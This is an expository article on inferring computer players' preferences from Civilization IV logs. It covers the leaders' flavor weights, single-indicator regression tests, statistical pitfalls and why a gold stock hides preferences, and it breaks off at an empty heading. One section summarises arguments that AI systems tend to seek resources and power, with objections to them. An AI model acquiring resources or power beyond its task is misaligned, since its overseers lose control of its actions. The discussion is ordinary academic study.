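# Inferring an agent's preferences from its behaviour in strategy games, and what a single indicator can show

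## Preferences, game logs and the problem of working backwards

Inferring preferences from play means using the record of a game to work out what an agent that played it wants. The agent is whoever or whatever chooses the moves, which may be a scripted computer player, a person, a trained neural network or a language model. A preference is how much weight the agent gives to an outcome when it chooses, for instance how much it cares about money compared with territory. Strategy games suit this kind of inference because they offer many worthwhile outcomes that compete for the same resources, and the software can log many numbers at the end of every turn.

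Researchers cannot check most inferences about a player's preferences. They may conclude that a player likes money, but there is no record of what the player really wanted. Civilization IV, a commercial game that Firaxis released in 2005, is an exception. Its designers gave each computer-controlled player, or leader, a set of preference weights and stored them in a text file that anyone can open. A researcher can infer a leader's preference from its play and then check it against the file.

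### Where the question came from

Economists were the first to work on this problem. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone, without reference to the buyer's psychology. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another was affordable has revealed a preference for the first. In machine learning, Stuart Russell posed a similar question in 1998 for agents that act over many steps, and Andrew Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000. Their method, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), computes reward functions under which the observed behaviour would be optimal or nearly so. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and the method assumes that the agent maximises the sum of those numbers over time, with later ones discounted.

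Game researchers came to the question by modelling opponents. *Player Modeling in Civilization IV* (Spronck and den Teuling, 2010) traces explicit opponent models to 1993, when two groups began adding them to the search programs that play board games. Most opponent models are what the paper calls action models, which store the move a player is likely to make in a given situation. A preference model describes what the player wants. It can explain a move and may carry over to situations nobody has seen before, which an action model is unlikely to do. Preference models are much harder to build because preferences, unlike actions, are not visible. The wider field is called player modelling, which *Player Modeling* (Yannakakis, Spronck, Loiacono and colleagues, 2013) defines as the study of computational models of players in games.

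### The rules that matter

Each player in Civilization IV leads a civilization from 4000 BC onwards, and a normal game lasts up to 460 turns. Cities are the main asset. Wender (2009), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into Strategy Games*, describes the three resources a city draws from the map squares around it. Food feeds the population and lets it grow, production turns into soldiers, workers and buildings, and commerce pays for research and brings in gold. Culture comes mostly from buildings such as temples, schools and great monuments called wonders, and it expands a civilization's borders.

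Building, expansion and war compete with one another. A city can't build a temple and an army at the same time. New cities eventually bring in more of everything, but they also cost upkeep. *How to do better at Civ4 than you probably are*, a player's guide, gives a rule of thumb of about 5 gold a turn. A player can declare war at almost any time, though most turns pass in an uneasy peace.

There are six ways to win: conquer everyone, control most of the world's land and people, raise several cities to a very high level of culture, launch the first starship, win a diplomatic vote, or have the highest score when time runs out. Wender lists population, territory, technology and wonders as the components of the score. Military strength does not count towards it. The variety of ways to win helps make inferring preferences from the game both interesting and hard. A civilization that accumulates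 a lot of culture may have a leader who strongly prefers culture, but it may also be heading for a cultural victory or pushing back a neighbour's border.

### What a log contains

A state is the whole situation at one moment, including every city, unit, treaty and technology. An action is something the agent can do in that state, such as ordering a city to build a barracks. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. For example, Wender replaced the game's procedure for choosing city sites with a learning agent. For that task, a state was just the positions of the player's cities and the order in which they were founded, and an action was founding a city on a free square. Even in this simplified version, a player with up to four cities on the "tiny" map can be in about 845 billion different states.

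Observers never see an agent's whole policy. A game passes through only a few hundred states, and they can't tell what the agent would have done in the others.

The logs, or game records, in the Civilization IV studies do not contain the players' actions. In *Agents Behavior and Preferences Characterization in Civilization IV*, Machado, Rocha and Chaimowicz (2011) used indicators, which are quantities recorded at the end of each turn, such as the amount of gold or the number of cities, because they considered these much easier to collect and interpret than every order. In their example, a city finishes a military unit in the same turn that a worker starts on a road. The military score rises at once, but the road hardly changes any score for a long time because it only makes other actions more efficient. The log for that turn therefore reflects only one of the two orders, although both came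 from the same leader with the same preferences.

Some indicators are stocks and some are rates. A stock is the amount held at a moment, and a rate is the amount that comes in per turn. The studies record both for culture: a total, and the gain per turn. For a quantity that nobody can spend, the total is simply all the past gains added up. Gold is different, since every purchase lowers the stock:

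$$\text{gold}_t = \text{gold}_{t-1} + \text{income}_t - \text{spending}_t$$

### Forwards and backwards

The forward problem is to work out what an agent will do, given its preferences, the rules, the map and the opponent. In Civilization IV, anyone can solve it by starting the game and watching. The inverse problem is to infer the agent's preferences from its behaviour.

The weights in the leader file go by the name of flavors. A reply in Slobadog's thread *What does &lt;Flavors&gt; mean?*, on a forum for Civilization players, explains how they enter a decision. When a leader has to choose a technology to research or something to build, the game gives each option a value. Every option also has flavor values of its own. The game multiplies these by the leader's weights and adds the result to the option's value. In symbols, for an option $x$ in state $s$:

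$$V(x,s) = B(x,s) + \sum_f w_f \, m_f(x)$$

Here $B$ is the value the rest of the code assigns to the option, $w_f$ is the leader's weight for flavor $f$, and $m_f(x)$ is how much of that flavor the option has.

The forward problem is to work out what a leader will build from its weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a temple has a basic value of 40 and a culture flavor of 8, and a barracks has a basic value of 60 and a military flavor of 6. A leader with a culture weight of 5 and no military weight values the temple at 40 + 5 × 8 = 80 and the barracks at 60, so it builds the temple. A leader with a military weight of 5 and no culture weight values the temple at 40 and the barracks at 60 + 5 × 6 = 90, so it builds the barracks.

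An observer who sees a leader choose the temple can narrow down the leader's culture weight, w. If the leader has no military weight, it chooses the temple only when 40 + 8w is more than 60, so w must be above 2.5. The game uses only the values 0, 2, 5 and 10, so this choice rules out 0 and 2 but doesn't distinguish between 5 and 10. A choice between the temple and a barracks with a basic value of 100 would distinguish them, because a leader with weight 5 would build the barracks and a leader with weight 10 would build the temple.

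This inference depends on the observer knowing both basic values, both flavor values, and that these two options were available. If the basic values are unknown, the leader may have built the temple because the situation called for one, so the choice puts no limit on the weight. Someone who has only the log never sees the choice, just a culture total that climbs a little faster some turns later. Another leader could have reached the same total with more cities and fewer temples in each.

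Identifying a preference means narrowing the preferences compatible with the data to one, or to a class whose members differ only in ways that do not matter. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) defines such a class by treating two reward functions as equivalent if an agent would behave identically under both in every possible environment with the same states. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because subtracting 1 from each reward in the first set and dividing by 3 gives the second. The difference is one of units, like dollars and cents, so being unable to detect it does not matter. The weights 5 and 10 in the temple example fit the one choice equally well but lead to different behaviour elsewhere, so an observer who cannot tell them apart is missing something real about the leader.

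### The leaders and their weights

The original game has 26 leaders, whose flavors are their tendencies to invest in culture, the economy (gold), food production (growth), the military, religion and research (science). According to Spronck and den Teuling, each leader has either one flavor at 10 and the rest at zero, or one at 5, another at 2 and the rest at zero. Aggression is a separate number from 1 to 5, which they interpret as the tendency to expand and declare war.

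Players of the game were reading these numbers before academics used them. In a forum thread called *civ personalities*, one player had noticed that some leaders seem compelled to found a religion, while Hatshepsut does so much less reliably even though her civilization is spiritual. This is a small example of the inverse problem, but the player was able to look up the preferences by opening the file. Isabella has religion at 10 and nothing else, while Hatshepsut has culture at 5 and religion at only 2.

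Six leaders appear in the first research dataset, and Spronck and den Teuling give their weights as follows.

| Preference | Alexander | Hatshepsut | Louis XIV | Mansa Musa | Napoleon | Tokugawa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Culture | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Growth | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Military | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
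| Religion | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Science | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The table has only six leaders for seven preferences. Tokugawa is the only one with any interest in science, and Alexander is the only one with any interest in growth, so anything else peculiar to Alexander will look like an effect of the growth weight. The two leaders with a military weight of 5 also have by far the highest combined aggression and military numbers, so a large army in this group could come from either the military weight or aggression.

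### The weights are not the whole cause

The table only partly explains how the leaders play. Spronck and den Teuling attribute their styles mostly to special-purpose code. Their best example is Tokugawa, who has the highest science weight of the six but tends to do badly at science, because he refuses to make deals with other players and so gets no technology from them. They add that without the high weight he would fall far behind. Someone who inferred the leaders' interest in science from their research ranking would get Tokugawa wrong because of his refusal to make deals, which none of the seven numbers describes.

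The same file contains dozens of other settings for each leader. The Civilization Modding Wiki's *Civ4LeaderHeadInfos* page lists numbers for how readily a leader builds wonders, starts wars, makes peace and shares technology. Its entries on espionage and vassal states suggest a later, expanded edition of the game, so the exact values may differ from those in version 1.61, which the researchers used. One setting that matters for the table above is the share of their gold that leaders will offer in a trade. Louis XIV and Mansa Musa will both offer up to 20 per cent, and every other leader up to 5 per cent, even though Louis XIV has a gold weight of 0 and Mansa Musa a gold weight of 5. The Mansa Musa page on Fandom, a site of fan-written encyclopedias, lists his gold weight of 5 and religion weight of 2 along with a peace setting of 9 out of 10 and an unusual willingness to share technology,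 either of which could affect how rich he becomes.

Napoleon has a similar complication. A contributor to another forum thread, *Let's fix the weak leaders*, found that his setting for building military units was 40 per cent, the highest of any leader. This setting is separate from his military flavor of 5 and his aggression of 4, and all three push the size of his army in the same direction. When army size is used to infer one of them, the other two are confounders because they also affect it.

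Some important decisions seem not to use the flavors at all. According to Wender, the standard code picks a site for a new city by scoring every square on factors such as nearness to water, distance to friendly and enemy cities, and the yield of the surrounding land. None of the factors he lists is a leader's flavor. He also describes the computer player as almost completely deterministic, with chance confined to combat, although the modding wiki lists various odds for starting a war, which seem to conflict with that description. If Wender is roughly right, the differences between two games with the same leader come largely from the map, the opponent and luck in battle, and hardly at all from random choices by the leader.

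### Several things called a preference

In this literature, "preference" refers to several things, and an inference can be right about one and wrong about another.

Hatshepsut's preference for culture is a parameter in code, the 5 next to "culture". When a researcher fits a model to someone's choices, a preference is a weight in a utility function, set to whatever value best reproduces those choices. The weight belongs to the researcher's model and may not match anything inside the agent. People also use "preference" for a disposition to choose, a regular tendency in behaviour whatever its source. Tokugawa's refusal to trade is a very strong disposition of this kind, though no flavor produces it.

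Human players' preferences are not stored in a file, so researchers usually rely on self-reports instead. Spronck and den Teuling asked two people to comment on their own games, state their focus and note the turn on which they changed it. The researchers then translated these comments into numbers on the leaders' scales, a step they regard as the main problem with that part of their study. If a model's prediction differs from one of these numbers, the error may be in the model, the player's account or the translation.

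### Den Teuling's dataset

The logs behind the Civilization IV studies come from Freek den Teuling's 2010 master's thesis at Tilburg University. The game does not normally let the computer play against itself, so he and Spronck adapted a modification called AiAutoPlay that does. They ran duels between two leaders on the "tiny" map, with both starting on the same continent and at a difficulty level that favours neither. Each of the six leaders played each of the other five eight times, for 40 games per leader and 120 in all. Machado and colleagues, who later reused the data, report that the six leaders were chosen randomly, which would explain the gaps in the table.

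At the end of every turn, the software saved a record of the game from one player's point of view. Each record held 25 basic indicators, including the number of cities and units, population, land, wealth, score, declarations of war, and values for culture, industry and military power. Den Teuling derived more than 100 others from these by comparing a player with its opponent or with its own earlier turns. He and Spronck used only information that a human player could obtain in a game against another human, because they wanted to apply the method to people eventually. They accepted that such a short summary of a complex game leaves out a lot of information.

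Games lasted between 240 and 460 turns. Spronck and den Teuling dropped the first 100 turns of each before training their model, because the opening goes much the same way whoever is playing. That left almost 55,000 records, or about 9,000 per leader. This count somewhat overstates how much information the data contain, because turn 201 of a game looks very much like turn 200, and all 9,000 of a leader's records come from the same 40 games and the same column of the table.

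The duel format also limits what the games can show. With a single rival there are no alliances to join and no third party to trade with, so players have few chances to reveal preferences that would show mainly in diplomacy. But the games are short, need few resources to run and are easy to compare, and Machado and colleagues could use them to ask whether a leader with a higher weight for something ends up with more of it, a simpler question than the one den Teuling had started with.

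## Testing one indicator at a time in Civilization IV

For each preference they studied, Machado and colleagues picked one leader in den Teuling's logs who has it and one who doesn't, and checked whether a related indicator grew faster for the first. They covered culture, growth and gold, and called the work a preliminary study. Spronck and den Teuling had fed all their indicators to a learning algorithm at once, but Machado and colleagues thought it would help to understand the data first.

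### The design

For every turn, the researchers averaged an indicator over a leader's 40 matches, which gave one curve of up to 460 points. They then fitted a straight line to the curve:

$$y = b_0 + b_1 x$$

Here $x$ is the turn number, $y$ is the average value of the indicator, $b_0$ is the height of the line at turn 0, and $b_1$ is how much the indicator rises per turn. The researchers cared mainly about $b_1$. When a curve was clearly not straight, they either took a root of the values before fitting the line or split the game into two periods and fitted a line to each.

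They judged each line by its coefficient of determination, R², which is the share of the variation in the points that the line accounts for. R² is 100 per cent when every point lies on the line. They also calculated a confidence interval, or range of plausible values, for each coefficient of the line, usually at the 99 per cent confidence level. They concluded that the indicator distinguished the two leaders if the leaders' intervals for $b_1$ did not overlap.

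### Culture

For culture, they compared Hatshepsut, whose weight is 5, with Alexander, whose weight is 0. Total culture curves steeply upwards, because most of the buildings that produce it don't exist early in the game. A polynomial of degree five fits the curve well, so the fifth root of the total is close to a straight line:

$$\sqrt[5]{C_{\text{Alexander}}} = 1.7772 + 0.0183x \qquad \sqrt[5]{C_{\text{Hatshepsut}}} = 2.1366 + 0.0194x$$

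At turn 300, Alexander's line is at 1.7772 + 5.49 = 7.2672. Raising that to the fifth power gives a culture score of about 20,300. Hatshepsut's line is at 7.9566, which gives about 31,900, or 57 per cent more. Her slope is only 6 per cent steeper than his, but the fifth power magnifies small differences. About half of the gap comes from her higher $b_0$, which reflects her lead early in the game.

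Culture per turn ranks the two leaders in the same order as total culture. Its fourth root plotted against turn number is nearly a straight line, and the lines imply that at turn 300 Alexander gains about 249 culture per turn and Hatshepsut about 370. Both indicators distinguish the two leaders at 99 per cent confidence, but they are not independent evidence, because total culture is the sum of the gains per turn.

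Machado and colleagues considered this result almost perfect. They thought culture was probably the easiest preference to isolate because only buildings generate it. But leaders also have traits, which are fixed bonuses separate from their flavors. According to GameSpot's *Civilization IV Profile Preview*, Hatshepsut is Creative, which gives each of her cities 2 extra culture and lets her build theatres and coliseums twice as fast. She is also Spiritual, so she builds temples twice as fast. Alexander has neither trait, so Hatshepsut would probably produce more culture than him even if her culture weight were zero.

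The fitted lines allow a rough estimate of how much the Creative bonus matters. At turn 100, Hatshepsut has about 3.5 cities, so the bonus adds about 7 culture a turn, half of her lead of 14. At turn 300, it adds about 13 a turn out of a lead of 121. These figures leave out the faster construction, whose effect is harder to estimate. Her culture weight may well explain much of the remaining lead, but these logs can't show that. Of den Teuling's six leaders, only Hatshepsut and Louis XIV have the Creative trait in the original game, according to Civilization Wiki's *Creative (Civ4)*, and they are also the only two with a culture weight of 5. So in any comparison in this dataset between a leader who prefers culture and one who doesn't, only the first has the bonus.

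### Growth

None of the six leaders has a growth weight of 5, so the researchers used Alexander, whose weight is 2, and compared him with Hatshepsut again. Napoleon might have been a better comparison. Like Hatshepsut, he has no growth weight, but he shares Alexander's military weight of 5 and is almost as aggressive, whereas Hatshepsut differs from Alexander on nearly everything.

The three indicators tested were the number of cities, the number of land tiles, and the number of "plots", which are land and water tiles together. All three rise quickly while there is free land and then level off, so each needed two lines, one before and one after a break at turn 200 or 220.

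The number of cities distinguishes the leaders. Up to turn 220, Alexander gains 0.0314 cities a turn and Hatshepsut 0.0296, or one new city every 32 turns for him and every 34 for her. The published 99 per cent intervals do not overlap, but the difference is small. At turn 220, the model's lines give Alexander 7.4 cities and Hatshepsut 7.1. The gap between each leader's first and second lines is bigger. Alexander's second line starts at 6.7 cities and Hatshepsut's at 6.3, so both leaders appear to lose about 0.7 of a city between turns 220 and 221. This apparent drop probably occurs because expansion has already slowed by then and the first line overshoots.

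Land and plots did not distinguish the leaders in the expansion period. Hatshepsut's lines are slightly steeper than Alexander's. Machado and colleagues point out that a leader can also gain territory through culture, without founding more cities. Hatshepsut's interest in culture therefore confounds land as a measure of interest in growth.

### Gold

The test for gold compared Mansa Musa (weight 5) with Louis XIV (weight 0). GameSpot lists Mansa Musa as Financial, a trait that adds 1 gold on every map square that already yields 2, so he should have an additional advantage.

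Gold per turn rises in an almost straight line for both leaders, with an R² of 96 per cent for Mansa Musa and 99 per cent for Louis XIV. Louis XIV's income grows slightly faster, and at turn 300 he earns about 96 gold a turn on the fitted lines, compared with about 91 for Mansa Musa. The published intervals overlap, and the researchers concluded that a leader's preference for gold apparently doesn't affect its income.

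They then tested the amount of gold each leader held. Since income grows linearly, they expected this amount to follow a quadratic curve, but it didn't, because players spend their gold. The best fit they found was two straight lines per leader, and according to the published intervals, none of the four slopes differed significantly from zero, even at 90 per cent confidence.

### Describing behaviour and discriminating between preferences

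The table gives the published slopes and R² values for the indicators that a straight line fitted well. The values for cities, land and plots cover only the expansion period.

| Indicator | Leader with the preference | Leader without it | Slope with | Slope without | R² with | R² without | Published intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture, fifth root | Hatshepsut | Alexander | 0.0194 | 0.0183 | 99.85% | 99.86% | Separate |
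| Culture per turn, fourth root | Hatshepsut | Alexander | 0.0101 | 0.0096 | 99.11% | 98.93% | Separate |
| Cities | Alexander | Hatshepsut | 0.0314 | 0.0296 | 97.17% | 96.80% | Separate |
| Land | Alexander | Hatshepsut | 0.490 | 0.504 | 97.90% | 93.76% | Overlap |
| Plots | Alexander | Hatshepsut | 0.818 | 0.890 | 99.15% | 98.05% | Overlap |
| Gold per turn | Mansa Musa | Louis XIV | 0.342 | 0.385 | 96.14% | 98.72% | Overlap |

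Every R² in the table is above 93 per cent, even for the indicators that failed to distinguish the leaders. The lines for plots fit better than the lines for cities, yet only cities distinguished the leaders. Machado and colleagues call land descriptive but not discriminative. R² measures how closely a line fits one leader's own points, not how far that line is from another leader's. If the points for two leaders with opposite preferences fell exactly on the same straight line, R² would be 100 per cent for both, and the indicator would be useless for telling them apart.

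An indicator can also follow a trend badly and still differ between two leaders. After turn 200, the lines for land have an R² of only 24 per cent for Alexander and 50 per cent for Hatshepsut, and the researchers saw no point in comparing them. But a low R² is normal for a nearly flat line, because there is hardly any trend to explain, and at turn 300 Hatshepsut's line is about 7 tiles above Alexander's. Hatshepsut has no growth weight, so this difference does not help in inferring a preference for growth.

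### A mistake in the published intervals

One of the results for gold doesn't add up. After turn 340, Mansa Musa's line for gold held has an R² of 94.67 per cent over 120 points, but its published slope is 6.27 plus or minus 11.67. A line that accounts for nearly all of the variation in 120 points can't have a slope that might be zero. For a straight line through $n$ points, the slope divided by its standard error is

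$$t = \sqrt{\frac{R^2\,(n-2)}{1-R^2}}$$

which comes to about 46 here. The 90 per cent margin should be about 0.23.

The margins for culture, cities, land, plots and gold per turn show the same problem. Apart from rounding, they match what the formula gives if one puts in the variance of the points around the line instead of the standard deviation. The variance is smaller than the standard deviation when the standard deviation is below 1, and larger when it is above 1. The published margins are therefore too narrow for cities and the roots of culture, where the points lie within a fraction of a unit of the line, and too wide for tiles and gold, where they are several units away or more. The indicators that "worked" in the study are exactly the ones whose margins are too narrow.

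With the correct formula, culture still distinguishes Hatshepsut from Alexander easily. The intervals for the cities slopes just touch at 99 per cent and are separate at 95 per cent, while those for land still overlap. Plots and gold per turn now distinguish the leaders at 99 per cent, but for both indicators the leader without the preference has the steeper slope. All four slopes for the gold stock are clearly different from zero.

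This strengthens the case against relying on a single indicator. The published result for gold income suggests that the indicator is uninformative, but the corrected result suggests that it is misleading, because anyone who took faster-growing income as a sign of preferring gold would wrongly pick Louis XIV. A statistical difference between two leaders shows that they played differently, but not which of their many differences was responsible.

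### Problems with averaging

Even the correct formula treats the turns as independent observations, although successive turns of a game are nearly alike. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, fitted lines to random walks, which are series that move up or down by chance at each step and have no trend. The lines still had an R² of about 44 per cent, however long the series was, and the usual tests were strongly biased towards finding a trend. Cities and culture do grow over a game, so the trends here are real, but the dependence between turns makes the slope estimates look more precise than they are.

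*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an example of how large the effect can be. An experimenter takes ten measurements from each of two rats and tests whether the average differs from 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a difference. The p-value rises to 0.287, which is hardly any evidence, when the two rats are the independent units. In the Civilization study, the matches correspond to the rats. A better test would fit a line to each match separately and compare one leader's 40 slopes with the other's. Even those slopes wouldn't be entirely independent, since Alexander and Hatshepsut played each other in eight of the 40 matches.

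Averaging also raises R² because it removes most of the variation between matches. According to Macmillan's statistics textbook, correlations based on averages are usually higher than those based on individual cases. In a small demonstration from Dartmouth, *Graph of averages regression line*, replacing the individual data points with averages raises the correlation from 0.93 to 0.99, while the fitted line hardly moves. Machado and colleagues don't publish how much Alexander's number of cities varies between matches. Suppose, for illustration, that individual matches differ from the average by a standard deviation of two cities. A line fitted to the individual records would then have an R² of about 50 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for the averages.

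The average curve may not look like the curve of any single match. The number of cities in a match goes up in whole steps, sometimes several in quick succession after a conquest, and averaging over 40 matches smooths the steps into a slope. Psychologists have had the same problem with learning curves. According to *Slow or sudden*, averaging over animals makes learning look gradual even though many animals go from novice to expert quite abruptly.

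The averages for late turns may also be unrepresentative. The number of records that Spronck and den Teuling report implies that the average match lasted about 325 turns. Since none ended before turn 240, no more than about 16 of a typical leader's 40 matches can have lasted to turn 460. If the averages for late turns include only the matches still in progress, the end of each curve reflects a smaller and unusual group of games that nobody had won earlier.

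Someone who wants to infer a preference usually has one match to go on, not an average of 40. What matters then is how far apart the two leaders' averages are compared with the spread between matches. *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* sets out the relation for two groups of patients:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_0}{\sigma} \qquad t = d\sqrt{N}$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_0$ are the group averages, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within a group, and $N$ is the number of cases. A larger $N$ increases $t$, so with enough cases even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. But $N$ has no effect on $d$, which determines how much the groups overlap.

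With the invented spread of two cities, the gap of a third of a city at turn 220 gives a $d$ of 0.17. An observer who guessed "Alexander" whenever a civilization had more than 7.2 cities would be right about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A thousand more matches would make the difference between the averages more certain but would not improve the guess.

Culture would be a better indicator. If culture scores at turn 300 had a standard deviation of 10,000, also an invented figure, $d$ would be about 1.2 and the same kind of guess would be right about 72 per cent of the time. That is useful, but more than a quarter of guesses would still be wrong, and the observer would need to know beforehand that the player was either Hatshepsut or Alexander. *The meaning of significant mean group differences for biomarker discovery* reaches a similar conclusion about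 medical diagnosis. Using autism as its example, it finds that even differences with a $d$ between 0.5 and 1, which researchers usually regard as moderate to large, are not enough to make a measure a diagnostic test.

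## Why a resource stock can hide a preference

Machado and colleagues could not distinguish Mansa Musa, who prefers gold, from Louis XIV, who doesn't, by the gold they earned or held. The amount of gold a leader holds is a poor indicator of preference because any of the leader's preferences can affect it and gold is useful for almost every goal in the game.

### What a treasury adds up

The gold a player holds after turn $T$ is its starting gold plus all its income since then, minus all its spending:

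$$G_T = G_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}(I_t - S_t)$$

A player that started with nothing and now has 150 gold may have earned 200 and spent 50, or earned 10,000 and spent 9,850.

In the forum thread *SDK DoGold() function question*, Kael posted the game code that updates a player's treasury. At the start of a player's turn, the code calculates net income, adds it to the treasury, and resets the treasury to zero if the result is negative. A player that runs out of money goes on strike and starts losing units from the second turn of the strike. Kael was asking about a computer player that had 26 gold, about 800 units and a deficit of 682 gold a turn, and was still building. Judging by the treasury alone, an observer would have taken it for a small, poor civilization.

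Preferences affect both income and spending. According to Machado and colleagues, a new city costs more than it earns, so a leader who wants growth has less gold for a while. Culture widens a civilization's borders, which brings in resources, so a leader who wants culture may get richer without trying to. Leaders also receive gold when they can't finish certain buildings, such as a wonder that a rival completed first. A leader who likes culture and keeps losing races to build wonders will collect some gold this way.

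Some of these effects change direction during the game. The researchers attribute the jump in gold after about turn 300 to the discovery of mercantilism and to most cities becoming profitable. The extra cities that made a leader poor at turn 150 may make it rich at turn 350. On the fitted lines, Louis XIV and Mansa Musa both hold about 75 gold at turn 100 and just over 130 at turn 300. Louis XIV then leads until about turn 415, when Mansa Musa overtakes him. Depending on the turn, someone comparing their treasuries could conclude that the two are about equal or that either one is richer.

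A high gold weight influences what a leader researches and builds. A leader that acts on this weight by building banks will earn more gold, but the weight doesn't make the leader save it.

How much gold a leader keeps depends partly on its government. A contributor to the thread *Gold use by the AI*, which discusses a later edition of the game, says that a computer player under a system called Universal Suffrage spends almost all its gold on buildings and units. Two leaders with the same preferences and income could therefore hold very different amounts.

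A leader may also save gold for a purpose other than wealth. Another thread, *AIs available gold*, reproduces the code that sets how much gold a computer player will offer in a trade. A player with a deficit holds back enough to cover it for 12 turns at normal game speed, a reserve the code labels a "research buffer". For example, with 600 gold and a deficit of 40 a turn, it would keep 480 and offer at most 120. An observer might take the 480 gold as a sign that the player loves money, when its purpose is to pay for science.

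In the same code, a leader's gold-trading percentage helps set a ceiling on its offer and is not a share of its treasury. The game calculates the ceiling by multiplying the percentage by the player's population and by the number of turns since the two players met, plus 10. The thread lists a percentage of 5 or 10 for every leader, while the Civilization Modding Wiki lists 20 for Louis XIV and Mansa Musa. Whichever values are right, the setting affects how much gold leaders trade but is not a preference for gold.

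### Means and ends

Something has final value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it helps the agent get something else. Gold in Civilization IV has a lot of instrumental value because it pays for upkeep, better weapons and gifts to other players. Machado and colleagues think this is why gold failed as an indicator. Every leader needs gold throughout the game and can get it in many ways, whereas culture is less essential.

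Researchers have made the same point more generally about artificial intelligence. Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with very different goals would tend to acquire resources, because resources help with most goals. Nick Bostrom included resource acquisition in what he called instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues then proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), showing that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

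In a small invented game, a player can either build a temple now or collect gold, which will later buy a barracks or a library. The player will end up with only one of the three buildings, and each is equally likely to be its favourite. Collecting gold is therefore the best first move for two players out of three, even though no player values gold for itself. An observer who sees a player collect gold can conclude only that the player's favourite isn't the temple.

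There are good objections to the general claim. The 2021 theorem covers optimal behaviour for most mathematically possible reward functions. People don't choose an agent's goals at random from that set, and a scripted leader in Civilization IV doesn't play optimally. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow found that agents with random desires would favour choices that leave them more choices later, but he found no similar bias towards acquiring resources.

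The arguments also cover both getting and using resources, and gold in a treasury has not yet been used. Machado and colleagues point out that accumulated gold may count as a waste of resources in the game. If nearly every leader has a use for gold, we would expect them all to seek a good income, but not necessarily to have a full treasury.

Even if the general claim is false, a player's stock of gold is weak evidence of a preference for gold when the other goals that player might have also require it, as they do in Civilization IV. A programmer training an agent to win by culture might even reward it for gold along the way, a practice known as reward shaping.

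### Two leaders with 160 gold

An invented formula shows how different preferences can produce the same treasury. Suppose that at some point in the game

$$\text{gold held} = 100 + 20\,w_{\text{gold}} + 12\,w_{\text{culture}} - 20\,w_{\text{growth}}$$

where each $w$ is a leader's weight for that preference. A leader with a gold weight of 5 and a growth weight of 2 holds 100 + 100 − 40 = 160 gold. A leader with a culture weight of 5 and no interest in gold or growth holds 100 + 60 = 160. The first leader earns more and spends the difference on new cities.

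A second indicator can separate these two leaders. If the number of cities is 4 plus half the growth weight, the first leader has five cities and the second has four. But a player with weights of 2 for gold, 5 for culture and 2 for growth would have the same 160 gold and five cities as the first leader. A third indicator, culture per turn, can tell them apart. If it is 10 plus six times the culture weight, the first leader gains 10 culture a turn and this player gains 40. With all three indicators, no two sets of weights give the same results.

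The general rule comes from linear algebra. Put the indicators in a column $y$, the weights in a column $w$, and the effect of every weight on every indicator in a matrix $A$:

$$y = a + Aw$$

Here $a$ holds the constants, such as the 100 in the gold formula. Two sets of weights $w$ and $w'$ are indistinguishable when $A(w - w') = 0$. To rule this out for every pair of distinct weight sets, $A$ must have full column rank, meaning no preference's column of effects is a linear combination of the others. A matrix with fewer rows than columns can't have full column rank, so separating seven preferences takes at least seven indicators, and seven of them must be linearly independent. Adding income would not help if every weight affected it exactly half as much as it affected gold held.

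This rule assumes that weights can take any value. Civilization's leaders have only a few permitted combinations, and 2, 5 and 2 isn't one of them, so fewer indicators might be enough. For example, if the culture effect in the gold formula were 13 instead of 12, the leader who prefers culture would hold 165 gold, and an observer could tell the two leaders apart by gold alone. But in a real match, luck and the map would probably change the treasury by far more than 5 gold.

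Researchers also have to estimate the effects in $A$. With seven preferences, each indicator has eight unknowns (one effect per preference, plus the constant). Den Teuling's data contain six leaders, so only six different sets of weights. Thousands more matches between the same six leaders would give very precise averages for each leader but would still not determine the eight unknowns.

### How much one number is worth

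The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, and it is the last factor in Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid y)}{P(H_2 \mid y)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(y \mid H_1)}{P(y \mid H_2)}$$

A treasury of 160 gold has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two leaders who both average 160. An observer who thought the two leaders equally likely before seeing the treasury should still think so after seeing it.

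Now suppose that the treasury is 200, that gold varies between matches in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50, and that the choice is between a leader with only a gold weight of 5, who averages 200, and one with only a culture weight of 5, who averages 160. The likelihood ratio is

$$e^{(200-160)^2/(2 \times 50^2)} = e^{0.32} \approx 1.4$$

If the two were equally likely at first, seeing 200 gold raises the probability that the leader prefers gold from 50 to 58 per cent, so it is weak evidence. The same 200 gold is fairly strong evidence if the alternative is a leader with none of the three preferences, who averages 100 gold. The likelihood ratio is then about 7.4, and the probability rises from 50 to 88 per cent.

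The comparison therefore has to include the other preferences a player might realistically have. An observer who knows nothing about the player must average over them, weighted by how common each is. In the invented game with the temple, a player who loves gold always collects it, and a player with random tastes collects it two times out of three. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so seeing the player collect gold raises the probability that it loves gold from 50 per cent to only 60 per cent.

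### Confounders behind the successes

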